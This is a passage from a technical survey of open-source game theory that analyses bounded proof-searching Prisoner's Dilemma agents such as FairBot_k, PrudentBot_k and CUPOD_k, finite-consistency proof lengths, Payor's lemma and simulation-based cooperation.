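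*Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (Bilotta, 2025) describes HOLMS, a library that grew out of the HOL Light prover. It has just under 6,000 lines of code and covers K, T and K4 as well as GL. Its emphasis is on trustworthy proofs and reusing the same method across logics. Bilotta demonstrates it on examples of modal reasoning but does not time it on a benchmark suite.

Benchmarks for GL are therefore scarce, and the results for K and S4 are only a rough guide to GL. Accessibility between worlds is transitive in both GL and S4, but Löb's axiom gives GL provers a stopping rule that S4 provers lack.

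The shortage matters little for matches between modal agents, because the chain calculation determines their outcomes without a general GL prover. It matters more to a designer who asks about all opponents at once.

### Typical worlds give the wrong answers

Another way to define "typical" for GL is to fix the formula and pick the arrangement of worlds at random. Verbrugge (2021) proved in *Zero-one laws for provability logic* that, as the number of worlds grows, every formula of GL is either valid in almost all finite arrangements or invalid in almost all of them.

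Deciding which of the two holds is easier than deciding whether GL proves the formula, if standard conjectures in complexity theory are right. If the values of the letters at each world are also random, and the formulas use only a fixed, finite set of letters, the question is in P, because checking the formula in one fixed arrangement is enough. With two letters, this arrangement has 16 worlds. If the formula instead has to hold under every assignment of values, and the number of letters is unlimited, deciding whether it fails in almost all arrangements is NP-complete.

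This is less useful to agents than it looks, because almost all large arrangements have an unusual structure. Daniel Kleitman and Bruce Rothschild showed that nearly every finite partial order has just three levels, with about half of its elements in the middle level and a quarter in each of the others. Such an arrangement has no sequence of more than three worlds in which each sees the next. The formula □□□⊥ is therefore true at every world, which makes it "almost surely valid" even though it is false in arithmetic.

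An agent that relied on typical arrangements would mispredict some matches. For example, WaitFairBot_2 cooperates with CooperateBot, but on the chain it cooperates only from world 3 onward. Almost all arrangements lack worlds of level 3 and above, so "WaitFairBot_2 defects" is almost surely valid. The typical-case problem is easier partly because it leaves out the worlds that determine what agents actually do.

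### The case for optimism

The strongest evidence that real instances are easy comes from propositional satisfiability. Engineers checking hardware and software produce formulas with millions of clauses, and modern programs routinely solve them. The same programs can fail on an unsatisfiable random formula that has fewer than a thousand variables and is near the satisfiability threshold, so size is a poor guide to difficulty.

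In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed one explanation for why many practical formulas are easier than the worst case: they have a small "backdoor", a set of variables that, once given values, let a fast method solve the rest. In some formulas with several thousand variables, they found backdoors of only about a dozen. A dozen variables have 4,096 possible settings, which a computer can try in moments.

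This evidence is relevant to agents because formulas from software verification are also statements about what programs do. People write programs in parts that interact in limited ways. Agents' code would probably have this structure too, and would have more of it if players wrote their programs so that others could verify them.

Benchmark results call for caution for two reasons. First, engineers often design systems with verification in mind and give up on checks that prove too hard, so benchmark collections are partly selected for manageable formulas. Second, a typical verification question is whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within a certain number of steps, whereas FairBot_k has to prove something about a program that is itself searching for proofs, and the short proof of this uses a general argument about all budgets. Success at checking circuits is therefore weak evidence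 about FairBot_k's task. The three modal suites also contain no sentences of PA about bounded proof search.

### An opponent can choose a hard program

In a game, the other player may pick a program because it is hard to analyze, whereas hardware designers don't usually design circuits to defeat the verifier. Good average performance on benchmark formulas therefore gives no protection if the opponent can choose hard instances.

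A player can do this with little computation by using random 3-SAT. The player generates a random formula F with n variables and six clauses per variable, then submits a program that tries every setting of F's variables, defects if one makes F true, and otherwise cooperates. By the counting argument, F is almost certainly unsatisfiable, so the player can be nearly sure that the program will cooperate without being able to prove it. To verify the program, FairBot_k needs a proof that F is unsatisfiable. Listing all 2^n settings takes far too long, and any Resolution refutation is also exponentially long. PA might have a shorter proof, but FairBot_k would still have to find it.

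Against FairBot_k, this trick, like other obscure programs, hurts only the player who uses it. But CUPOD_k cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so a player can exploit it by reversing the program above to defect if no setting makes F true. The program then almost certainly defects, but CUPOD_k cooperates unless it can prove within its budget that F is unsatisfiable. If the program defects and CUPOD_k cooperates, the player gets 3 and CUPOD_k's owner gets 0. It doesn't matter here whether hard instances are rare, because a player can produce one with a few hundred coin tosses.

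The program has to go through about 2^n settings before it acts, so if the rules of the game limited running time, they would exclude the program for large n. Two agents with equal limits would still have to rely on proofs about each other's proof searches, and there is no benchmark or agreed distribution for those instances.

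## Can a bounded agent prove that another agent's search fails?

When two copies of FairBot_k meet, each has to prove that the other's search succeeds. A successful search finds a proof, and an agent can confirm in the shared proof system S that this proof exists. To prove that a search fails, an agent instead has to show that no text of at most k symbols is a proof of the sentence in question.

PrudentBot tests whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. To pass FairBot_k on this test, it needs a proof that FairBot_k's search fails, because FairBot_k defects against DefectBot only after a failed search. The unlimited PrudentBot gets this proof by running the test in the stronger system PA+1.

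Barasz and colleagues wrote that "with the right parameters" all their theorems would hold for bounded, runnable versions of their agents. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues listed whether a bounded PrudentBot exists among their ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues identify the difficulty, which is that every agent in their framework searches for proofs in the same system S. PrudentBot therefore has no stronger system in which to prove that another agent's search fails, and can only raise its search budget.

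### A program that contradicts its own proofs

When a search with budget k fails, there isn't always a proof of at most k symbols that it failed. Duclaux and colleagues call such a proof a certificate, and their counterexample is a program called AntiBot. AntiBot searches, within budget k, for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose the search succeeds. Then S has proved that AntiBot defects, but AntiBot cooperates. This cannot happen, because S is sound.
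2. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot defects against itself" is true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols.
3. A certificate that the search fails, plus a few lines about AntiBot's code, would be a proof of that sentence. The certificate must therefore be longer than k symbols, give or take those few lines.

S can certify any failed search by going through all the texts, but that certificate is far too long to be useful. AntiBot shows that some certificates need more than k symbols, but not that all do, because AntiBot, unlike FairBot_k, was designed to defeat its own search. For FairBot_k's search against DefectBot, the length of the certificate depends on how many symbols S needs to prove its own consistency up to a given length.

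### How long are proofs of finite consistency?

The finite consistency statement Con_S(n) states that S has no proof of a contradiction of length at most n. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove this for all n at once. S can prove it for any single n by checking every text of length at most n, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) notes that the number of such texts grows exponentially with n. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether there are proofs whose length is polynomial in n.

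Friedman also proved a lower bound, which he never published: the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. The sentence Con_S(n) itself has only about lg n symbols, so for large n its proofs are far longer than the sentence. Pudlák describes the argument as a finite version of Gödel's. It uses a sentence δ that amounts to "this sentence has no proof of at most n symbols". If δ had such a proof, it would be false and S would have proved a falsehood. So δ is true, and all its proofs are longer than n symbols. But δ also follows from consistency:

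1. Suppose δ had a proof of at most n symbols.
2. S could then verify that this proof exists, using at most E(n) symbols, where E is the proof expansion function from the bounded Löb theorem. That verification is a proof of "δ has a proof of at most n symbols", which is the negation of δ.
3. The two proofs together give a contradiction of roughly n + E(n) symbols.
4. So if S has no contradiction of that length, δ is true. S can carry out this argument in relatively few symbols.

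Let m be about n + E(n). A proof of Con_S(m) can be turned into a proof of δ with a little extra work, so any proof of Con_S(m) must have roughly n symbols or more. With the degree-16 bound on E, n is about the 16th root of m. This bound is very weak at realistic sizes, since n is only about 2.4 when m is a million.

Pudlák obtained a much better lower bound, of order n/(log n)², for systems with a rule due to J. Barkley Rosser. Under this rule, once a proof has established that something has a certain property, later lines can call that thing c without repeating the property. For n equal to a billion, n/(lg n)² is about a million, though the bound also contains an unspecified constant. Pudlák thinks the same bound probably holds for some other systems in which a proof can state an assumption once instead of repeating it on every line, which S does not allow.

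Pudlák also answered Friedman's question by showing that polynomial-length proofs exist. The natural way to show that a theory is consistent is to argue that its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and a contradiction is not true. PA cannot do this for all proofs at once, because it cannot define truth for all its own sentences. But a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity. The short proof of Con_PA(n) gives such a partial definition and then uses it in one general argument that covers every proof of up to n symbols.

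The polynomial bound holds for finitely axiomatized theories that can code finite sequences of their own objects. It also holds for theories whose axioms follow a schema of a certain form, including PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. S differs from PA only in having two names for the numbers 0 and 1 and an axiom about them, so the bound also holds for S. Pudlák improved the bound to a linear one for finitely axiomatized theories with Rosser's rule.

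Bounded agents need to know whether Con_S(n) has a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and report that it is open. The bounds above allow proofs of √n or n² symbols. Even a linear upper bound would not answer the question, because a proof of linear length could have n/10 symbols and fit within a budget of n, or have 10n symbols and exceed it.

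### From consistency to a certificate of failure

Suppose an agent searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, of a sentence φ that S can refute in r symbols. Combining such a proof with the refutation would give a contradiction of about k + r symbols, so if S has no contradiction that short, the search fails. A certificate of this failure therefore consists of a proof of Con_S(k + r), or of Con_S for a slightly larger number, and a short argument that connects it to φ.

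In FairBot_k's search against DefectBot, φ is "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot_k". Anyone who reads DefectBot's code can refute φ in a few lines, so r is tiny compared with a large k. The certificate is then about as long as a proof of Con_S(k). The table gives this length for a search limited to a million symbols, under various guesses about the length of the shortest proofs of finite consistency.

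| Assumed length of the shortest proof of Con_S(n) | Approximate length of the certificate | Fits in a budget of a million? |
|---|---|---|
| √n | 1,000 | yes |
| n/10 | 100,000 | yes |
| 10n | 10 million | no |
| n² | 10^12 | no |
| n^16 | 10^96 | no |

Because Pudlák's upper bound is polynomial, an agent whose budget is a large enough power of k can always certify a failure of this kind at budget k. That power could be small or impractically large. Two agents cannot both have this advantage over each other, since each would need a much larger budget than the other. If their budgets are equal, whether they can certify each other's failures depends on the bounded consistency problem.

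The method also requires that S can refute φ cheaply. It does not apply to AntiBot, which searches for a true sentence.

### FairBot_k against CupodTrollBot

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program called CupodTrollBot, which defects only against CUPOD_k. CUPOD_k cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CupodTrollBot searches, within budget k, for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD_k. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

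Its match against FairBot_k goes as follows.

1. The sentence "FairBot_k is CUPOD_k" is false. S is sound, so the sentence has no proof of any length. CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates, whatever k is.
2. FairBot_k looks for a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. That is true, but only because CupodTrollBot's search fails. FairBot_k therefore needs a certificate of that failure within its own budget.
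3. The two programs' codes differ, and S can prove this in a few lines. A sufficiently short proof of Con_S(n), for an n slightly above k, would therefore give FairBot_k its certificate.
4. There is no way around consistency. If S had a contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would derive "FairBot_k is CUPOD_k" from it, because a contradiction implies everything. CupodTrollBot would find that proof and defect. So any proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates also shows that S has no contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols.

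Duclaux and colleagues make the last step precise. For large k, if FairBot_k's sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, then S proves Con_S(k − O(log k)) in at most k + O((log k)²) symbols. Determining the outcome of this one match is therefore at least as hard as determining whether S can prove finite consistency in that few symbols.

If no certificate fits, FairBot_k defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot cooperates and gets 0. If one fits, both cooperate and get 2 each. No result so far guarantees the same outcome for every large k.

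As with other programs that are hard to verify, the loss falls on the programmer, who could easily have avoided it by having CupodTrollBot compare the two texts directly instead of searching for a proof that they are equal. For large k, the rewritten program would treat every opponent as the original does. The comparison is a short computation because the texts contain k in binary, so FairBot_k could prove its result and would cooperate.

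FairBot_k may also have to prove that its own search fails. DBot, for example, runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. To prove that DBot will cooperate, FairBot_k has to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails. DBot never searches for a proof, but this match has the same two possible outcomes as the one against CupodTrollBot.

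Duclaux and colleagues analyzed all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself. They settled 69 for large k and left open the other nine, which depend on certificates of failure. Four of the nine involve FairBot_k, and the other five involve CIMCIC_k, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's.

They also tested how much the unsettled matches matter in a population of eight of these programs, where programs that earn more become more common. When they assumed that certificates never fit, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they assumed that certificates always fit, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end of the simulation, although FairBot_k was spreading in them extremely slowly.

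### What becomes of PrudentBot

A bounded PrudentBot is easy to define. PrudentBot_k cooperates if it finds two proofs of at most k symbols each, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues count this definition as an answer to whether a bounded PrudentBot exists, but it doesn't settle whether PrudentBot_k behaves like the unlimited PrudentBot. The table gives its results for large k, with PrudentBot_k's action and payoff first.

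| Opponent | If certificates do not fit | If certificates fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C (3, 0) | D, C (3, 0) |
| DefectBot | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) |
| FairBot_k | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) |
| PrudentBot_k | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) |
| CUPOD_k | D, C (3, 0) | D, D (1, 1) |

If the proof that FairBot_k's search fails is too long for PrudentBot_k's limit, PrudentBot_k can't prove that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so it defects. FairBot_k then defects too, because "PrudentBot_k cooperates" is false and so has no proof. Two copies of PrudentBot_k also defect against each other, because each defects against DefectBot only after a failed search, and the other can't prove that the search fails. PrudentBot_k therefore earns one point more than FairBot_k does against CooperateBot, but against FairBot_k or a copy of itself it earns one point less than FairBot_k earns against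 its own copy. An author who expected to meet mostly FairBots would do better to submit FairBot_k.

Short certificates aren't always good for PrudentBot_k. If they fit, CUPOD_k can prove that PrudentBot_k will defect against it, and it defects in return.

The unfavorable column depends on running both tests in the same system with the same budget. If PrudentBot_k could run its DefectBot test in S plus the axiom that S is consistent, FairBot_k would pass easily. As Pudlák points out, a theory that proves the general consistency of S can prove each Con_S(n) in about log n symbols, by substituting n into the general statement. S can confirm in a few lines that FairBot_k passes, so the bounded Löb theorem leads to mutual cooperation, just as Löb's theorem does for the unlimited agents. A stronger system therefore helps a bounded PrudentBot unless the rules make every agent use the same system.

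Even without compute budgets, this remedy fails against a FairBot that itself searches in the stronger system, because PrudentBot would then have to prove that system's consistency. Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot can use a system many steps above PA for the DefectBot test, which lets it cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

PrudentBot might also work with two budgets, k for the first test and a suitable power of k for the second, so that the certificate fits. FairBot_k would only have to prove that the certificate exists, without writing it out. S should be able to prove this in few symbols because Pudlák's construction follows the same pattern for every n. This may be the kind of parameter that Barasz and colleagues had in mind. However, an exhaustive search for the longer certificate would take far more time unless PrudentBot's author supplied the construction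 in advance.

### FairBot_k against CUPOD_k

One match in which both searches fail has a definite outcome at every budget. FairBot_k defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates, and CUPOD_k cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when k is large, FairBot_k defects against CUPOD_k and CUPOD_k cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, and if the symmetry were exact, they would have to take opposite actions. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects.

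Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument. Exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. For example, if a proof system represents C as 0 and D as 1, a proof about cooperation could be a little shorter than the matching proof about defection. The search for one proof might then succeed while the search for the other fails.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions identically. S has a constant for each action and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They call the exchange of the two constants transposition. The argument then has four steps:

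1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout. The axioms of PA don't mention the constants, the axiom about the actions turns into an equivalent axiom that S also contains, and the rules of logic work the same way for any constant. The result is a proof of the transposed sentence with exactly as many symbols.
2. Sentences refer to programs by code numbers, and an ordinary numeral contains no action constants to exchange. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with an expression that builds its code from the two constants. Exchanging the constants in the name of FairBot_k gives the name of CUPOD_k.
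3. When the two programs meet, the sentence that CUPOD_k tries to prove is the transposed version of the one that FairBot_k tries to prove. By step 1, either both sentences have proofs of at most k symbols or neither does. The two searches succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions.
4. FairBot_k is unexploitable, which rules out the case where it cooperates and CUPOD_k defects. So FairBot_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates, for every k.

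FairBot_k gets 3 and CUPOD_k gets 0. Both searches fail, although the sentences they look for are true. If FairBot_k could certify within its budget that CUPOD_k's search fails, it would have a proof that CUPOD_k cooperates, and it would cooperate instead of defecting. So in this match, as in AntiBot's, a search fails and no agent with budget k can certify that it does.

This does not settle the bounded consistency problem. A proof of Con_S(n) helps certify a failure only when S can refute the sentence the search is looking for. CUPOD_k searches for a proof that FairBot_k defects, which is true, so S cannot refute it. The outcome follows from a symmetry argument that is made outside the game and that neither program has to find.

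The proof covers S and any other system with the same exact symmetry. In a system that codes the actions unequally, small differences in proof length could still matter. The method also works only when the two programs are mirror images of each other, so it settles the match between CIMCIC_k and its mirror image but not the match between FairBot_k and CupodTrollBot.

### Opponents that search in a stronger system

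A polynomially larger budget is enough for an agent reasoning in S to certify that a search in S fails. If the opponent searches in a stronger theory T, the agent needs proofs in S of Con_T(n), which Pudlák's upper bound does not cover. Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is a theory T for which S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). A stronger version of the conjecture is that this holds for every T that proves S is consistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so if the stronger version is true, an agent reasoning in PA could not certify the failures of a FairBot that searches in PA+1, even with a budget of k^100, once k is large enough.

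*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes what this would mean for a skeptic, called Ulphia, who accepts only statements about proofs of feasible length. Any proof that anyone could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so she might still think it worthwhile to look for a contradiction.

Proving the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. This is because Pudlák shows that if NP = coNP, then a single theory has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements of every consistent theory in the class he considers. Freund and Pakhomov point out that proving even the case of PA and PA+1 would have this consequence. Khaniki (2019), in *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain*, restates the question in propositional logic. The conjecture is false exactly when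 some propositional proof system is optimal, meaning that its shortest proofs are never more than polynomially longer than those of any other system.

An agent can sometimes certify that a search fails in a theory stronger than its own. Freund and Pakhomov add to PA a "slow" consistency statement. It asserts that the part of PA with induction axioms up to complexity x is consistent whenever a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at x. The function has a value at every x, but PA cannot prove this, so the slow statement is weaker than ordinary consistency. PA still cannot prove the slow statement. Freund and Pakhomov show that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of the stronger theory. An agent that reasons in PA could therefore certify failures in that theory with a polynomially larger budget.

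An opponent's author could also pick a theory that makes failures hard to certify. Pudlák shows that if the conjecture is true, every theory in the class has an extension with no polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency. The extension adds infinitely many axioms, each stating that one particular text is not a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory T. Proving the extension's finite consistency within the extension would in effect require proving Con_T(n).

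### Where the ten open problems stand

Duclaux and colleagues obtained results on four of the ten problems that Critch and colleagues posed.

| Problem | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | FairBot_k against CUPOD_k | FairBot_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates, at every budget, for S |
| 5 | CUPOD_k against CIMCIC_k | Depends on two certificates of failure |
| 6 | FairBot_k against DIMCID_k | Both defect, for large k |
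| 9 | Does a bounded PrudentBot exist? | Yes, but its cooperation depends on certificates of failure |

Problem 6 turned out to be easy, although Critch and colleagues thought it very similar to problem 5. As the refuted example about CooperateBot showed, DIMCID_k defects against every opponent when k is large. FairBot_k is therefore searching for a proof of a false sentence, so it finds none and defects. No other agent has to prove that this search failed.

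In problem 5, somebody does. Critch and colleagues had already ruled out the case where CUPOD_k defects and CIMCIC_k cooperates, since CUPOD_k defects only if its opponent provably does. Duclaux and colleagues show that each of the other three outcomes corresponds to one answer about proof lengths:

- If CIMCIC_k can prove within its budget that its own cooperation would imply CUPOD_k's, both cooperate.
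- If it can't, but CUPOD_k can prove within its budget that CIMCIC_k defects, both defect.
- If neither proof fits, CUPOD_k cooperates and CIMCIC_k defects.

If either proof could be found within the budget, S could also prove its own finite consistency up to about k in about k symbols, so the problem is at least as hard as the one behind CupodTrollBot. Swapping the two actions turns this match into FairBot_k against the mirror image of CIMCIC_k, so two of the nine unsettled pairings are the same question.

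Problems 7 and 8 are to develop a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, and to write a program that uses it to report how large a budget each match requires. For matches like these, the program would need the lengths of certificates of failure, so a complete version would have to solve the bounded consistency problem.

Failed searches also cause the difficulty in problem 10, which adds a third action, "encroach" (E), to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Encroaching is more tempting than defecting and does more harm. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with −2, while mutual encroachment gives both players 0. Critch and colleagues want a program, CDEBot, that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, otherwise defects if it can prove mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. CDEBot should reach mutual defection with EUPOD_k, which encroaches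 unless it proves that its opponent defects.

CDEBot considers defecting only after its search for a proof of mutual cooperation fails, so EUPOD_k must prove that this search fails before it can prove that CDEBot defects. Because EUPOD_k never cooperates, S can easily refute the sentence that CDEBot searches for first, so a proof of finite consistency would show that the search fails. One possible solution is to give CDEBot's first search a much smaller budget than its second. If the first budget is a small enough power of k, Pudlák's upper bound guarantees that the proof that the first search fails fits within k, and that search could still be long enough to find a Löbian proof of cooperation with FairBot_k.

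## Can agents cooperate without each searching for the whole proof?

When FairBot_k meets a copy of itself, both programs search separately for the same Löbian proof. A programmer could reduce this work by giving the agents an easier statement to prove, having them run each other's code, or sending the proof with the program so that the opponent only has to check it.

### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a specially built sentence that refers to itself. James Payor found a related result that does without one, and Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, used it to design agents that cooperate. Payor's lemma is:

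If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

A second post, Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that provable cooperation leads to actual cooperation. The lemma then says that a group cooperates if it is willing to cooperate whenever it is provably trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), because an implication is true whenever its conclusion is true.
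2. PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), because line 1 turns any proof of x into a proof of □x → x.
3. PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ □(□x → x), because PA can confirm that line 4 has a proof.
6. PA ⊢ x, from lines 5 and 3.

Critch counts about 18 lines in a proof of group cooperation that first derives Löb's theorem, but a proof budget is measured in symbols.

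The lemma also relies on fewer facts about provability than Löb's theorem, which requires PA to prove that whatever is provable is provably provable. The lemma's six-line proof never uses this. The post *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds even in K, the basic modal logic.

In exchange, Payor's lemma needs a stronger assumption, from which it derives line 4. Löb's theorem assumes only line 4 itself. The code of two FairBots supplies only line 4, so the agents need a different rule to use Payor's lemma.

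### Agents that use the lemma

Let A be "the agent cooperates with its opponent" and B "the opponent cooperates with the agent". A comment under Critch's post defines an agent by A ↔ □(□A → B). This agent, which we can call the Payor agent, cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would make its opponent cooperate. Two Payor agents with different source code cooperate for the following reasons:

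1. A proof of B is easily extended to a proof of □A → B, which is what the first agent looks for. So PA ⊢ □B → A.
2. The same argument with the agents exchanged gives PA ⊢ □A → B.
3. Line 2 is the sentence that the first agent needed to prove, so it cooperates. Line 1 does the same for the second agent.

Against FairBot the proof is shorter still, because □A → B is simply FairBot's definition.

For a group, let E be "everyone cooperates". Each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E. Together, the members' rules imply □(□E → E) → E, and E then follows by the lemma. The members can use different proof systems if □ means "provable in every member's system".

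With unlimited search, the Payor agent treats every opponent exactly as FairBot does. If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so the agent cooperates. Conversely, if the agent cooperates, PA can confirm this and so proves □A. Together with the proof of □A → B, this gives a proof of B. The agent is therefore unexploitable and, like FairBot, cooperates with CooperateBot. In a note added to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor concedes that such constructions may be closer to Löb's theorem than Payor first thought.

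Payor's lemma may be more useful for agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post from November 2025, interprets Löb's theorem to mean that trusting a belief is the same as having it. This equivalence fails for probabilities, since a forecaster can be nearly certain that a forecast of rain is accurate without thinking that rain is likely. The lemma looks easier to adapt, but the post does not give a decision procedure for the probabilistic case.

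### What happens with a limited budget

A runnable Payor agent needs a proof-length limit on each of its two boxes. In a comment, Critch suggests a long limit for the outer box and a short one for the inner box, but notes that the calculations are not yet written out precisely. For example, the agent could search for a proof of at most k symbols of this sentence: "If a proof of at most k/2 symbols shows that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates."

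A rough count suggests that two copies cooperate. If there were a proof of at most k/2 symbols that one copy cooperates with the other, one more line would turn it into a proof of the whole sentence. That proof would have about k/2 + O(lg k) symbols, so the agent would find it and cooperate. This argument itself proves the sentence in only O(lg k) symbols, so for large k the agent finds a proof. The argument doesn't use the proof expansion function E, which made the bounded Löb theorem so computationally demanding.

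However, the agent may not be safe against DefectBot. Since DefectBot never cooperates, the sentence amounts to "no proof of at most k/2 symbols shows that I cooperate." An agent that proved this would cooperate and get 0. Another comment under the post raises this worry. The answer there is that PA can prove that a sentence has no proof up to a given length, though it cannot prove that a sentence has no proof of any length. If the inner limit were ten symbols and the outer limit a trillion, the agent could check every text of up to ten symbols, find no proof, and cooperate with DefectBot. With limits of k/2 and k, the outcome depends on whether a proof that no such short proof exists fits within k symbols.

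A different proposal in the comments ties the two limits together. The agent tries i = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k. At each stage, it looks for a proof of at most i symbols of the following statement, where C is a constant: if a proof of at most i + C symbols shows that the agent cooperates, then its opponent cooperates. The idea is that once the agent has found a proof of i symbols, it should take only C more steps to prove that the agent cooperates. That proof would satisfy the statement's condition, so the opponent would cooperate. According to the comment, two such agents cooperate when both their budgets are large enough, and otherwise both defect.

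Nobody has published a proof of this, and the constant C looks too small. To prove that the agent cooperates, S has to verify that the i-symbol proof exists, which can take up to E(i) symbols. An opponent might cooperate only if it finds a proof of at most i + C symbols that the agent cooperates. The agent's sentence is true of this opponent, so the agent may cooperate. But the opponent defects if the shortest proof that the agent cooperates is longer than i + C symbols.

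Replacing i + C with a limit L(i), slightly larger than E(i), would close this gap. Two copies should still cooperate, for much the same reason as before. A proof of at most L(i) symbols that the agent cooperates would, with one more line, prove the sentence for a stage just above L(i). The agent would find that proof and cooperate. This argument proves the sentence for stage i in O(lg k) symbols, so the agent can find a proof at a stage of about that size. It has enough stages if L(O(lg k)) is less than k, which is essentially the condition on E in the bounded Löb theorem.

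This is only a sketch, but it does not use bounded inner necessitation, which the bounded Löb theorem requires, so a complete proof might be easier to formalize than the one for FairBot_k. The agent would still have to search for its proof, even if it were shorter.

### Simulation with a way to stop

If two programs always simulate each other before acting, neither finishes, because every simulation starts another. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the resulting action. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

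When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of being the last, so a chain has 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that action, and so on back to the first. Both programs therefore always cooperate.

Because of the coin flip, the program cooperates with probability ε against DefectBot, which lowers its average payoff from 1 to 1 − ε and raises DefectBot's to 1 + 2ε.

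| ε | Average number of runs against a copy | Payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.002 |

The program is therefore slightly exploitable, but two copies still form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. A player who defects with probability q gets 2 − q(1 − 2ε) on average, which is no better than the 2 from cooperating. (Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of 2/3 because the payoffs there are 4, 3, 1 and 0.)

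Simulating a short program a hundred times takes almost no time, unlike an exhaustive proof search. Simulation also works on code too complicated to prove anything about, as long as the code runs quickly.

Even so, most of the runs achieve nothing. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld suggests analyzing both programs before running them, as a compiler does when it optimizes code. If the opponent is also an ε-grounded FairBot, the analysis could show that every chain ends in cooperation, making the runs unnecessary. This would be a small proof search limited to a few familiar patterns.

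Like FairBot, the program cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a mistake when a skilled player wrote the opponent. That player might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defected against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. There is less reason to cooperate with an opponent that nobody designed strategically.

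### Slow opponents

Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that an ε-grounded FairBot and the unlimited, proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, either because of its coin or because it copies FairBot. A proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, so the ε-grounded program would cooperate as well. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small change because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot has to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε.

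This result leaves out running time. To copy FairBot_k's action, the ε-grounded program has to run FairBot_k's whole proof search, so if that search takes longer than the age of the universe, the simulation does too.

A time limit can also prevent cooperation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the opponent's action, or defects if time runs out. Two BudgetBots defect against each other because each simulation starts another and the outermost clock runs out first.

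BudgetBot can also time out against an ε-grounded FairBot. Suppose each run takes a millisecond and ε is 0.001. BudgetBot accounts for half of the runs and tosses no coin, so one second allows about 500 tosses. The probability that none of them ends the chain is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Raising ε to 0.01 lowers this to about 0.7%, but FairBot then loses ten times as much to DefectBot.

A comment under the post proposes giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates. This guarantees that every program stops. But a simulated program would have fewer steps than a program in the real match, so an opponent could cooperate when it had few steps and defect when it had many. The random coin avoids this, because a program's coin tosses don't reveal whether it is being simulated.

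### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

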